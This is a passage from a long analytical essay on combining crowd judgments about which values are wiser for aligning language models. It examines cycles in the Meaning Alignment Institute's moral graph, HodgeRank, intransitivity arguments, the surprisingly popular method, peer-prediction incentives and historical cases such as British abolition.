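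In the chain, each value receives the same amount, b, from random jumps. B receives nothing else. A also receives 85% of B's score, for a total of 1.85b. D receives b plus 85% of A's score, or about 2.57b. The scores must add up to 1, so b is about 0.18, and the scores are 0.18 for B, 0.34 for A and 0.47 for D. D scores highest because its arrow comes from A, which also receives an arrow.

Part of D's lead therefore comes from a participant who compared A with B and may never have seen D. Counting that vote for D assumes transitivity: if D is wiser than A and A is wiser than B, then D is wiser than B. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this assumption in a footnote, where they say they think it holds for at least one step but needs more research. Their evidence is the 89% figure, which may show only that people accepted where their card ended up. The rise of "Informed Autonomy" under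 PageRank depends on the same assumption.

Majority votes can form a cycle even when every rater is consistent. If 60% of raters think A is wiser than B, and 60% think D is wiser than A, as few as 20% of raters may hold both views. The other 80% could think B is wiser than D. To guarantee that a majority thinks D is wiser than B, the first two percentages must add up to more than 150%, for example 76% each.

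A cycle can damage the scores more than you would expect from its size. The table shows what happens when adding an arrow from D back to B turns the chain into a cycle. In the last two rows, a fourth value, E, points to B.

| Arrows | E | B | A | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B → A → D | – | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| B → A → D → B | – | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| E → B → A → D | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
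| E → B → A → D → B | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

Without E, the extra arrow produces a three-way tie, which is reasonable, but when E is included, it reverses the order of the other three values. B goes from last of the three to first only because E's arrow enters the loop there. The differences are small, but a developer who only wants the winning value would train the model on B instead of D. If each arrow is based on about 15 votes, a few raters could determine which of the two wins.

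### One small cycle among 100 arrows

Klingefjord and colleagues call their graph coherent because they found only one small cycle, whose arrows they ignored when combining the votes. The Meaning Alignment Institute describes a stricter rule, under which the team draws no arrow that would create a cycle. If the team applied that rule before counting cycles, the rule partly explains why they found so few.

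Even without such a rule, one cycle is about what chance would produce. The estimate that follows is calculated here from the trial's published totals and doesn't appear in either account. If 100 arrows fall at random among 85 values, each pointing in a random direction, the expected number of cycles with k steps is approximately

[85! / (85 − k)!] / k × [100 / (85 × 84)]ᵏ

The first part counts the possible cycles through k values, dividing by k because a cycle has no starting point. The second part is the chance that every arrow in a given cycle exists and points the right way. Together they give an average of about 0.54 three-step cycles and 0.47 four-step cycles, so a random graph would have about one short cycle, like the trial's graph.

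The number is low because there are so few arrows, which left the raters little opportunity to contradict themselves. The 85 values make 3,570 pairs, and at most 100 of them have an arrow. Randomly placed arrows would connect all three pairs in only about two groups of three values. A quarter of such groups would form a cycle by chance, which gives the 0.54.

A random graph is expected to have about six loops, counting those of every length. That average is misleading because long loops tend to share arrows, so some random graphs have dozens of loops while others have one or none. The absence of long loops may be slight evidence of order, unlike the absence of short ones.

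The estimate also ignores contexts, the clustering of related values, and the earlier removal of disputed arrows, which could change it a lot. GPT-4 proposed pairs within clusters of related cards. If there were 17 clusters of five values each, with every arrow inside a cluster, chance would produce about 8.7 three-step cycles, and finding only one would be impressive. But if each cluster's arrows were also spread evenly over three contexts, and a cycle had to stay within one context, the expected number would fall back to about one. Removing disputed arrows would probably lower it further.

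An analyst with the trial's data could test this by keeping every arrow on its actual pair and in its actual context, flipping a coin for its direction, and counting the cycles. Repeating this several thousand times would show how unusual the real graph's number of cycles is.

A graph could pass this test because of GPT-4, which chooses the direction of each story, rather than because of the raters' judgments. Suppose GPT-4's stories always move from values that involve less personal growth to values that involve more. If raters approved every story, every arrow would point towards more growth. No cycle could form, because a path that always leads to more growth can't return to its starting point, but the raters would not have judged which values were wiser. Showing the same raters reversed stories would reveal this, because they would approve those too.

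### Measuring how well the votes fit a ranking

A better test of consistency is to have raters compare every pair in a small set of values. Five values make ten pairs, so collecting 15 votes per pair would require 150 votes, a tenth of what the original trial could have collected.

The statisticians Kendall and Smith proposed counting circular triads, the groups of three items in which the comparisons form a cycle. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, give the formula for n items when every pair has a winner:

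N = n(n² − 1)/24 − (1/8) × Σ (wins − losses)²

The sum runs over all the items. Suppose that among five values, one wins all four of its comparisons, two win two each, and two win one each. The first term is 5. The differences between wins and losses are 4, 0, 0, −2 and −2, so their squares add up to 24, and N is 5 − 3 = 2. There are ten groups of three, and on average a quarter of them would be circular if every comparison were decided by a coin toss, which gives 2.5. One value clearly wins, but two circular triads is only slightly below that average, so there is little reason to trust the order of the other four values.

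Counting triads treats a majority of 51% like one of 95%. Jiang and colleagues developed a method, known as HodgeRank, that uses the size of each majority. For every pair, it takes the lead, meaning the share of raters who favor one value minus the share who favor the other. It then gives each value a score so that the differences between scores match the leads as closely as possible, by minimizing

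Σ wᵢⱼ (sⱼ − sᵢ − Yᵢⱼ)²

where s stands for the scores, Yᵢⱼ is the lead of value j over value i, and wᵢⱼ is the number of votes on that pair. Whatever the scores can't explain is a flow that goes round in circles.

With three values and equal numbers of votes, the cyclic part of each lead is the sum of the leads in one direction around the loop, divided by three. The rest of each lead fits a ranking. The votes below are invented.

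| Comparison | Vote | Lead | Part that fits a ranking | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity over discipline | 75–25 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Family harmony over curiosity | 55–45 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| Discipline over family harmony | 65–35 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

The ranking puts curiosity 0.20 above the other two, which tie, but it accounts for little of how people voted. The squares of the leads add up to 0.35, and the squares of their cyclic parts add up to 0.27, or 77% of that. If the last vote had gone 65–35 the other way, with family harmony beating discipline, the cyclic parts would drop to 0.10 each and their squares to 9% of the total. A developer could then rely on the ranking, which would put curiosity and family harmony in a tie, 0.40 above discipline.

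Jiang and colleagues call this measure of fit a "certificate of reliability", and they stress that a large cyclic part isn't necessarily an error in the data. Where it occurs also matters. They imagine gourmets who can't agree how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. A ranking of these foods is reliable for foods that are far apart in it and unreliable for those close together. Similarly, raters of values might agree that several ways of helping someone think are wiser than handing them a list of viewpoints, without agreeing how to rank those ways.

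HodgeRank works even when some comparisons are missing, unlike the formula for circular triads. It can also detect a loop through six items when every complete group of three is consistent. Jiang and colleagues apply it to Netflix film ratings. More than 99% of the possible ratings are missing, but many viewers rate many films, so less than 0.22% of the pairs of films lack a comparison. In the moral graph, by contrast, at least 97% of the pairs have no arrow, so no method can check those pairs for contradictions.

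HodgeRank also needs a lead for each pair, which a yes or no to a single story doesn't provide. A new trial could calculate the lead by subtracting the reversed story's approval rate from the forward story's. This would largely cancel out the effect of people who tend to say yes regardless of the story before the search for cycles.

### Can "better than" itself go in a circle?

All these diagnostics treat a cycle as a departure from some underlying order. A few philosophers have argued there may be no such order, even for one careful person who knows all the facts.

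Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, begins with two questions that he has put to thousands of people. The first is whether it would be better to suffer a certain pain or a slightly milder one that lasts two, three or five times as long. He estimates that over 95% choose the shorter, slightly stronger pain. The second compares two very long lives. One has fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of excruciating torture, which the person later forgets. The other has sixteen bites a month and no torture. Again, well over 95% say that the life with the extra bites is better, however long the lives are.

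These answers conflict if "better than" is transitive. If we start with the two years of torture and make the pain slightly milder but several times longer, the first answer implies that the change is for the worse. We can repeat this step until the pain is as mild as one mosquito bite a month and lasts for most of a very long life. Every step made things worse, so by transitivity the torture is better than the extra bites, which nearly everyone denies. Temkin credits the first argument of this kind to Stuart Rachels, who also defended the idea in *Counterexamples to the transitivity of better than* (1998).

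Temkin used to conclude that "better than" isn't transitive, but he now considers that claim too strong. His argument shows that three attractive beliefs can't all be true, and he can't decide which to give up: that "better than" is transitive, that a pain is worse than a slightly more intense one if it lasts much longer, and that no amount of mild discomfort is as bad as torture.

He also explains why cycles matter to anyone who compares things in pairs. A person choosing among seven cars may test two, discard the worse one, test the winner against the next, and finish after six comparisons. Discarding a car is safe only if no later car can be worse than the discarded one but better than the one that beat it. If the comparisons form a cycle, the winner depends on which cars the buyer tests first.

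Muñoz shows how a single judge could end up in a cycle without changing any opinion. He imagines three philosophers scored for depth, elegance and funniness.

| | Dina | Ellie | Fumi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Elegance | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Funniness | 1 | 0 | 2 |

If the better philosopher is the one who wins on most dimensions, Dina beats Ellie, Ellie beats Fumi, and Fumi beats Dina. Adding the scores gives totals of 11, 7 and 3, and the cycle disappears. Muñoz doesn't recommend counting dimensions, because it ignores how large the differences are. But a hurried rater comparing two values cards might do something similar, counting the items on which one card seems better.

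The economist Ken Binmore and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve reply to Temkin and Rachels that the steps may never reach the mild pain, because pain that falls by ever smaller amounts can go on falling forever without becoming mild. They compare the argument to Zeno's paradox, in which Achilles never catches the tortoise because each advance is smaller than the last. *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* accepts that Binmore and Voorhoeve found a flaw in Rachels's argument. Their objection is weaker against a version that reaches the mild pain in a fixed number of steps, as Temkin's is meant to.

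*The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* replies more directly, building similar sequences out of combinations of good and bad experiences. Anyone who accepts the original reasoning must then either say that something good is worse than something that isn't good, or give up the idea of good altogether. The paper considers this impossible and concludes that the original arguments must fail too. I find this a persuasive reason to distrust long chains of small comparisons, though it doesn't show which comparison was wrong.

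Read strictly, MGE's definition of "wiser" seems to rule out cycles. If curiosity covers everything that discipline did, and a third value covers everything that curiosity did, then the third value also covers everything that discipline did. But raters probably say yes when a new value covers nearly everything, and small losses can add up. Suppose a parent moves from discipline to curiosity, then to letting the child choose what to study, then to letting the child choose whether to study. Raters might approve every step and still deny that the parent is wiser at the end than at the start. PageRank would give the last value the highest score.

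The Meaning Alignment Institute sees a danger of this kind. It would let a far more capable AI system extend the graph only if, among other conditions, a series of sound upgrades doesn't lead to a "biased or bizarre" result. A researcher could test this on the existing graph by taking chains of two, three and four arrows, writing a story that goes straight from the first value to the last, and asking new raters whether that person became wiser. If approval stays high over two arrows but drops sharply over four, credit shouldn't be passed along four arrows.

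## Can a crowd's predictions reveal what a minority knows?

MGE can put a rare value at the top of the graph, but only if most of the people who judge each story approve the change. Parents who have tried both discipline and curiosity may know something that other raters don't, but the graph won't reflect it if the others outvote them.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to recover knowledge that only a minority holds. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer it. The method then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the crowd predicted.

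The regression introduced earlier also used raters' beliefs about other people, but those beliefs were about how many people live by a value. Here each rater would predict how many of 100 other raters will say the narrator became wiser.

### The Philadelphia question

Prelec and colleagues asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who answered yes expected almost everyone to agree, while those who answered no expected to be in the minority. Prelec told MIT News, in *Better wisdom from crowds*, that people who expect to be outnumbered "deserve some extra attention".

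To explain why, he and his colleagues imagine two possible worlds. In the actual world, where Philadelphia isn't the capital, 60% of people say yes. In the other world, where it is the capital, 90% would. People know these percentages but not which world they live in, so they predict something between 60% and 90%. The actual share of yes votes is 60%, below the average prediction, so "no" wins with only 40% of the votes.

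The exact predictions depend on how likely people thought each world was before they searched their memories. Suppose they thought the two were equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, someone whose memory suggests yes gives Philadelphia a 60% chance of being the capital (0.9 ÷ 1.5). That person predicts that 78% of people will answer yes (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60). Someone whose memory suggests no gives it a 20% chance and predicts 66%. The table averages these predictions over the people who would answer each way.

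| World | Actual yes votes | Average prediction | Majority answer | Surprisingly popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia isn't the capital | 60% | 73% | Yes | No |
| Philadelphia is the capital | 90% | 77% | Yes | Yes |

The majority gives the same answer in both worlds, so its vote can't tell us which one is actual.

Asking people how confident they are doesn't solve the problem. Prelec and colleagues construct two cases in which two thirds of people answer yes with 67% confidence and the rest answer no with 83% confidence. The right answer is no in one case and yes in the other, so any formula that uses only votes and confidence must fail in at least one of them. People's predictions of the vote do differ between the cases. Based on the figures in the paper, people predict an average of about 81% yes votes where the right answer is no, and about 42% where it is yes. The actual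 yes vote is 67% in both, so the right answer gets more votes than people predicted in each case.

### Why the right answer beats its prediction

The general argument uses only two shares. Let v be the share of people who give the right answer in the actual world, and u the share who would give the same answer if it were wrong. For the answer "no" about Philadelphia, v is 40% and u is 10%.

The first step is to show that v is larger than u. People vote for an answer when their evidence makes it likely enough, so those who vote for it consider it more likely than those who don't. Learning that someone voted for the answer therefore raises the odds that it is correct. By Bayes' rule, v/u equals the odds after learning of such a vote divided by the odds before, so v/u is greater than 1.

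Now take a person who gives the actual world a probability of q. They predict that a share qv + (1 − q)u will give the right answer. This is less than v unless they are certain which world they are in. If q̄ is the average of everyone's q, the average prediction falls short of the actual vote by

(1 − q̄)(v − u)

In the Philadelphia example, q̄ is 56%, so the shortfall is 0.44 × 30, or about 13 points. People predict that 27% will choose "no", but 40% do. With only two possible answers, one can exceed its predicted share only if the other falls below its own, so only the right answer can win.

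The proof assumes a very large crowd of honest people who reason perfectly, start with the same probabilities for the two worlds, and know how people would vote in each. It also assumes that each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's, given which world is actual. Real crowds don't meet these conditions, but the conclusion can still hold under some departures from them. For example, if people predict only the vote in the world they think more likely, those who are right predict v and the others predict u, so the average is still too low.

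According to the formula, the shortfall is tiny if the vote would be nearly the same in both worlds, or if almost everyone is already sure of the truth. A few careless predictions could then reverse the result.

### Capitals, paintings and football

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items. They asked students about state capitals, online workers about general knowledge, dermatologists about whether skin lesions were malignant, and both art professionals and graduate students about the prices of paintings. The method made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote.

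The art results show how a minority can be right for a reason the method detects. Most paintings are cheap, so someone who doesn't recognize a painting sensibly guesses a low price. Because voters share this background knowledge, a majority vote counts it once for every voter. The average professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 painting above $30,000, but a majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

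The size of the improvement depends on how often the majority is wrong, and some of these questions were unusually misleading. Each question on the capitals test named a state's largest city, which often isn't the capital. For the general knowledge test, the team used pilot results to choose 80 questions, 39 of which the majority had answered wrong. Errors fell by 48% on the capitals test but by only 14% on the general knowledge test.

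Weak predictions may explain part of that difference. On 81% of the general knowledge questions, the average prediction was between 40% and 60%, compared with 22% of questions in the other studies. The economist Aurélien Baillon warned in MIT News that if people have no idea what others think and guess 50–50, the method returns the majority answer. Raters who have never discussed whether curiosity is wiser than discipline may well guess this way.

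In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) used the method to predict future events in three preregistered studies. The table shows the percentage of outcomes each method predicted correctly.

| Events and participants | Majority | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
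| 216 football games, students who did best on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| 110 US elections, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| 110 US elections, participants who did best on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| 110 US elections, self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| 465 basketball games, mostly fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The gains are small. Among the football experts, the method predicted two and a half more games correctly than the majority did, with a tie counting as half. FiveThirtyEight, a website that makes statistical forecasts, did better than any of these crowds.

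The results for self-described experts suggest that a moral survey might make the method worse if it selected raters by asking how wise they consider themselves. A quiz can identify people who know a lot about politics, but no comparable quiz identifies people who know which values are wise. Forecasts also differ from questions about capitals because there may be no minority that already knows the answer.

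### When a simple majority is already best

A more complicated method can't help if the majority already makes the best possible use of the votes. Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, work out when this happens for yes-or-no questions. In their simplest case, everyone has the same chance e of being wrong, below 50%, whichever answer is right. If s is the share of questions whose right answer is yes, the majority does as well as any method could exactly when

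e < s < 1 − e

Suppose that wisdom raters are wrong 30% of the time. No other rule then beats following the majority if between 30% and 70% of the stories describe a real gain in wisdom. But GPT-4 chooses pairs that look promising, so perhaps 80% of its stories describe a real gain. With 15 raters, it would then be better to accept an arrow even if it got only seven yes votes, because the high share of real gains outweighs a one-vote majority against it.

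Purificato and colleagues also consider raters who are wrong more often on one kind of question than on the other, such as people who tend to say yes. Suppose that raters approve 90% of real gains but also 40% of changes that aren't gains, and that half the stories describe real gains. By Bayes' rule, the best cutoff is now 11 of 15 votes. Knowing how raters make mistakes can therefore matter more than combining their answers more cleverly.

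These calculations assume that raters are right more often than wrong on both kinds of question. The surprisingly popular method is meant for questions like the one about Philadelphia, where most people are wrong. Nobody knows how often most raters are wrong about wisdom, so we can't say in advance which method would make fewer mistakes.

### Paying for honest answers

Prelec had already used predictions for a different purpose. Weaver and Prelec (2013) describe the Bayesian truth serum, a way of scoring surveys that gives people an incentive to tell the truth when they answer multiple-choice questions. It pays people more for answers that turn out to be more common than the crowd predicted. The score for an answer is

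ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

If 35% of raters say yes and the crowd predicted 22%, each rater who said yes scores ln(0.35 ÷ 0.22), or about 0.46, and each rater who said no scores ln(0.65 ÷ 0.78), or about −0.18. Raters also earn points for accurate predictions.

Honest answers should score best because people can treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. A rater who finds the astronomy story convincing has some reason to think others will too, and so expects more yes votes than an unconvinced rater does. The convinced rater therefore expects the crowd as a whole to underestimate "yes", which gives that answer the best expected score. An unconvinced rater can reason the same way about "no". This assumes a large crowd whose members start from the same beliefs and draw the same conclusions from the same opinion.

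The serum is a type of peer prediction, a family of methods that compare people's answers with other people's answers, or with predictions of them, when nobody can check the answers directly. Paying people for agreeing with the majority would be simpler, but they could then earn more by guessing the popular view than by giving their own. The serum is meant to remove this incentive. Most peer prediction methods guarantee that honesty is a person's best strategy only if everyone else is honest too.

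*Taking a closer look at the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Schoenegger and Verheyen, 2022) discusses the serum's use in experimental philosophy, where researchers ask ordinary people about thought experiments. Participants recruited online can earn more by rushing than by thinking, and researchers can't pay for correct answers because they don't know which answers are correct. In 2021, Schoenegger found that the serum changed how people answered some standard philosophical questions.

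He and Verheyen then ran a registered report, for which reviewers assess the study plan before the researchers collect data. They found no significant difference between participants under the serum and participants without an incentive. They counted this as a failure to replicate the earlier result but reserved judgment on whether researchers should use the serum, because their study could have missed small effects.

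A later registered report with 877 participants tested whether the serum would make people more willing to admit to socially undesirable views. Participants under the serum agreed with such views less often than those who received ordinary payment, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Perhaps people don't believe that honesty will earn them more, or don't understand the explanation.

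Even a working truth serum would solve only part of the problem with wisdom votes. It might discourage raters from clicking yes without reading, but it wouldn't correct the votes of raters who honestly call curiosity wiser because it is familiar or because the story moved them.

### When 35% of raters say yes

Suppose 35% of raters say the person in a story became wiser by moving from value A to value B, and raters predicted, on average, that 22% would say so. MGE would not draw an arrow from A to B, because 65% of raters didn't say the person became wiser. The surprisingly popular method would draw the arrow, because the share who did say so is 13 points higher than raters predicted.

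With 15 raters, the margin of error on the 35% is about 24 points either way, so chance could easily explain the gap. A study would need a little over 50 raters for a 13-point gap to exceed the margin of error, even ignoring errors in the average prediction.

Acquiescence could also produce the gap. Suppose that 17% of raters approve any story, 22% of the others approve this one after considering it, and nobody accounts for the automatic approvals when predicting the vote. The crowd will predict 22% approval, which is correct for the raters who considered the story, but total approval will be about 35%. If raters underestimate automatic approval, the method will favor "yes" on story after story.

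A researcher can use the reversed story here too, by collecting predictions for both directions and checking whether approval exceeds the prediction by more when the narrator moves from A to B than from B to A. If approval exceeds the prediction by 13 points for both stories, the raters have probably underestimated how agreeable other raters are.

A cautious team could leave the arrow out for now, instead of letting 35% of raters overrule the other 65%, and look for more raters who have lived by both values. Predictions would then help the team decide where to look for knowledge the majority might lack.

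### Ranking more than two values

The original method becomes impractical when people have to rank several items. Four values can appear in 24 different orders, and nobody can sensibly predict what share of raters will choose each one. Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, solve this by breaking the ranking into pairs. For each pair, they calculate a score, called a prediction-normalized vote. When everyone votes for either A or B, the score for B is

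V(B) = f(B) × [1 + g(A|B) ÷ g(B|A)]

Here f(B) is the share of people who vote for B, g(A|B) is the share that B's supporters predict for A, and g(B|A) is the share that A's supporters predict for B. Swapping A and B gives the score for A. With two answers, this amounts to dividing each side's votes by the share that its opponents predicted for it.

In the wisdom vote where B has 35% support, suppose that B's supporters predict 28.5% for B and the other raters predict 18.5%, which gives the average of 22%. If we count every other rater as a supporter of A, B scores 0.35 × (1 + 71.5 ÷ 18.5), or about 1.70, and A scores about 0.82, so B wins again.

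Hosseini and colleagues tested their method on 720 online workers, who compared four countries by population, four films by earnings or four paintings by price. The workers' votes alone and predictions alone were about as inaccurate as random guesses. Combining them gave much better rankings, and the method beat several standard voting rules. Asking for more detail only in the predictions helped more than asking for it only in the votes.

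*The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2024) extended the approach to longer lists. The researchers gave 432 participants small sets of items drawn from lists of 36. Their best version applied the method within each set, then combined the results into one ranking. Asking participants to choose the best two items from a set of five worked about as well as asking them to put the items in order. A model fitted to the answers classified fewer than 20% of participants as experts. The researchers note that no reliable ranking is possible if experts are too rare or everyone else's answers are too noisy.

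This format would suit a graph with 85 values, but both experiments used the right answers in ways that a study of values couldn't. The 2021 team asked people to predict only the order of the answers, such as which country would get the most votes, then converted that order into percentages using the numbers that worked best on questions with known answers. The 2024 team used the true ranking to choose items six places apart. A study of wisdom would have to ask for percentages directly and choose its sets some other way, and it might be less accurate.

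Treating each pair separately can also bring back cycles, so a researcher would still need the tests for consistency described earlier.

People have to put values into words before anyone can rank them. *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd* (McCoy, 2018) extends the method to questions without a fixed list of answers by asking people which answers others will give most often. A project could do this in interviews by asking participants which values they expect other people to mention most. It could then collect more stories about any value that came up more often than expected, even if few people held it.

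### What would the moral fact be?

The proof requires a fact that affects what people notice or remember, and people must share an idea of how opinion would differ if the fact were otherwise. The Philadelphia question meets both conditions, because Philadelphia either is the capital of Pennsylvania or isn't, and people can roughly imagine how a vote would go in each case. Prelec and colleagues suggest using the method for artistic merit and legal disputes, but they tested it only on questions whose answers someone could look up.

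The alternative is harder to imagine when the question is whether curiosity is wiser than discipline. If discipline were wiser, it's unclear whether children would behave differently or only the moral fact would change. Many philosophers think that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. This doesn't rule out the method, because people can be unsure about things that couldn't have been otherwise. Whether a large number is prime doesn't depend on what the world is like, but a teacher can still estimate how many students would call it prime if it were and how many would if it weren't.

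A more serious problem is that the proof works for any fact that influences the votes. Suppose a popular book has convinced its readers that curiosity is wiser, and nobody knows how many people have read it. If "yes" gets more votes than predicted, the book probably has more readers than people thought. The method has then detected a fact about the book's readership, whether or not the book is right about curiosity.

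The result's implications for a wisdom vote therefore depend on what "wiser" means. A moral realist believes that some moral judgments are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. For a realist, 35% approval against a predicted 22% can be evidence that B is wiser, provided people's moral impressions are at least somewhat sensitive to the truth.

But raters also have to agree about how sensitive people's votes are to wisdom. An admirer of discipline may think that most people will be won over by a charming story about curiosity, whether or not curiosity is wiser, while an admirer of curiosity may think that people approve such a story mainly when it is right. Averaging their predictions combines two incompatible views of how people form moral opinions, and the actual vote could be above or below that average for reasons unrelated to wisdom.

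An anti-realist denies that there are moral truths of this kind, perhaps because moral judgments express attitudes instead of describing facts. On this view, the result shows that people underestimated how many others approve of the change. That may encourage people who kept quiet because they thought they were alone, but it gives no reason to side with the 35%. An anti-realist could still use the method for factual questions that influence the vote, such as whether children who follow their curiosity finish their homework.

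The method fits best if "wiser" means that most people would endorse the change from one value to the other after living by both. This is close to MGE's definition, under which someone who has learned to choose by the wiser value no longer needs the other one. Whether people would endorse a change after trying it is a fact about people, even if nobody has measured it.

Suppose that 20% of raters have tried both values. If most people would endorse the change after experience, 90% of these experienced raters say yes. If most people wouldn't, only 20% of the experienced raters say yes. In both cases, 20% of the inexperienced raters say yes because they like the story. Total approval is 34% if the change is wiser and 20% if it isn't. Raters who know these percentages but not which case they are in will predict something in between. An approval rate of 34% would exceed their average prediction,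 and the method would correctly choose the answer given by only about a third of the raters.

The example works only because raters know how rare the relevant experience is and how it would affect people's votes. If experienced parents assume that most other raters are experienced too, they will predict too many yes votes, and the method may miss what they know. The question should also make the intended fact clear. A study could ask "Would most people who had lived by both values call this change a gain?" rather than whether the narrator became wiser. Raters would then predict how others will answer.

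### Raters who want to win

Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that a rater who wants an answer to win can deliberately predict few votes for it. MIT News calls this manipulation very hard, but a few dishonest people may be enough to swing a close contest.

Suppose that 35 of 100 raters vote for B. If they honestly predict 53% support and the other 65 predict 33%, the average prediction is 40%, which is higher than B's actual 35%, so B loses. If ten of B's supporters write 0% instead of 53%, the average drops to 34.7% and B wins, even though nobody has changed their vote. A group that cared how a chatbot talks about abortion could easily organize ten people to do this.

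If people are paid for accurate predictions, such lies cost them money. Prelec and colleagues suggest using the truth serum for this purpose. But a few cents won't stop someone who cares deeply about the result from lying, and the registered tests give little reason to expect the serum to keep people honest.

*Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (Schoenebeck and Tao, 2021) presents a procedure for people who care about the outcome and are not paid. Its main example is a university department deciding whether to hire someone. Some members would hire the candidate regardless of quality, some would reject the candidate regardless, and others would hire only a good one. The procedure is meant to find the "majority wish", the option most members would prefer if they knew how good the candidate was.

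Suppose 30% of raters support curiosity whatever the evidence, 25% support discipline whatever the evidence, and 45% want whichever value is wiser. If raters learned that curiosity is wiser, 75% would want it, and if they learned that discipline is wiser, 70% would want that. What a few people know could then change the outcome, but only towards what most people would choose if they knew it too. This may be easier to defend to the public than letting a view held by 35% of raters win because the crowd predicted that fewer would hold it.

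In Schoenebeck and Tao's procedure, people report their evidence and preferences and also predict other people's reports. If the others are honest, a group that coordinates its lies can't expect a meaningfully better result for all its members. Schoenebeck and Tao prove that this guarantee can't hold in general unless everyone knows what share of voters falls into each of the three groups. Members of a department may know roughly who will support a candidate from their own field, but raters recruited through Prolific don't know one another and can't tell how many others will back discipline whatever the story says.

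## Would these methods have sided with past moral minorities?

Whether curiosity is wiser than discipline has no established answer to check a method against. On some older questions, though, most people now accept a view that only a few held at the time. One could test whether each method would have favored such a view when it was still unpopular. A method that would have rated opposing slavery as wiser than tolerating it, even when most people tolerated it, might deserve some trust on questions that remain open.

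This test can't be run for most of history, because nobody recorded how many people held a given moral view. The test also requires asking those same people, at the same time, whether they thought someone who came to hold the view had become wiser, and how many others they expected to agree.

### British abolition without a survey

In 1787, twelve men in London, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee to end Britain's trade in enslaved Africans. Parliament banned the trade twenty years later, and in 1833 it passed the act that ended slavery in most British colonies. No survey from those years recorded both what Britons thought about slavery and what they thought other Britons believed, so we can only guess how the methods would have performed.

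The closest thing to a majority vote on the slave trade took place in the House of Commons, which rejected a ban in 1791 by 163 votes to 88, with only 35% of those voting in favor. A year later, about 390,000 people signed petitions against the trade. Most were men, perhaps one in seven adult men in Britain, but nobody counted the people who declined to sign.

The abolitionists were also a minority only among the people Parliament consulted. About nine in ten inhabitants of Jamaica were enslaved, and a vote that included them would surely have gone against slavery. The simplest method might therefore have given the right answer there if enslaved people had been asked. A project that recruits raters from an online panel can make the same mistake on a smaller scale by leaving out the people a policy affects most.

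The period offers a real transition story for a wisdom vote. John Newton captained slave ships until 1754, later became a clergyman, and in 1788 published *Thoughts upon the African Slave Trade*, a pamphlet confessing his shame at his part in the trade. Many British readers might have said that he had become wiser. But his story is less clear-cut than those GPT-4 wrote for the trial. Newton's religious conversion came before he took command of a slave ship, and he waited more than thirty years after leaving the sea to condemn the trade in print. A skeptical reader could attribute the change to age or fashion. Defenders of slavery also had witnesses, including naval officers who told Parliament that planters treated enslaved people well. A fair test would therefore have needed a reversed story too, perhaps about a critic of slavery who visited Jamaica and came home reassured.

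MGE's definition of "wiser" is a bigger problem than the storytelling, because abolition gave slaveholders no better version of what they would lose. Slavery was clearly one of the questions about power on which Klingefjord and colleagues expect cycles.

The surprisingly popular method would have sided with the 88 members of Parliament if members had predicted, on average, that fewer than 35% would vote for the ban. Members who had sat through the debate probably had a fair idea of the count, so their predictions would have been close to the actual vote. The wider public may have been further off. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown argues in *Moral Capital* (2006) that many Britons disliked slavery well before anyone organized against it, and that the crisis of the American Revolution helped turn this dislike into a campaign. If these Britons also believed that their neighbors were untroubled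 by slavery, a survey in 1770 could have found opposition to it surprisingly popular. But it is a guess that they believed this, and people who seldom think about a question may have no opinion about what others think of it.

Historians also disagree about why Britain turned against slavery, which affects how much credit a method would deserve for siding with the abolitionists. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the declining economic importance of the Caribbean colonies made abolition possible. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still growing when Parliament banned the trade. If Williams was right, later Britons may have agreed with the abolitionists partly because abolition had become less costly to the British economy. A method that sided with the abolitionists in 1787 would then have anticipated a change in Britain's interests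 without necessarily recognizing moral insight.

### Majorities that take themselves for minorities

Researchers have collected both opinions and predictions in studies of pluralistic ignorance, in which most people misjudge what most others privately think. To illustrate how people conform to a view they wrongly believe most others hold, Isenberg and Brauer (2024) cite a 1931 study in which Katz and Allport surveyed White fraternity members about admitting Black students.

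In 1975, O'Gorman reported a similar mistake on a national scale. Most white Americans in 1968 had substantially overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation. If the average guess was too high as well, and people could only answer for or against, then opposing segregation was the surprisingly popular answer. (The condition is needed because most people can guess too high while a few very low guesses pull the average down.)

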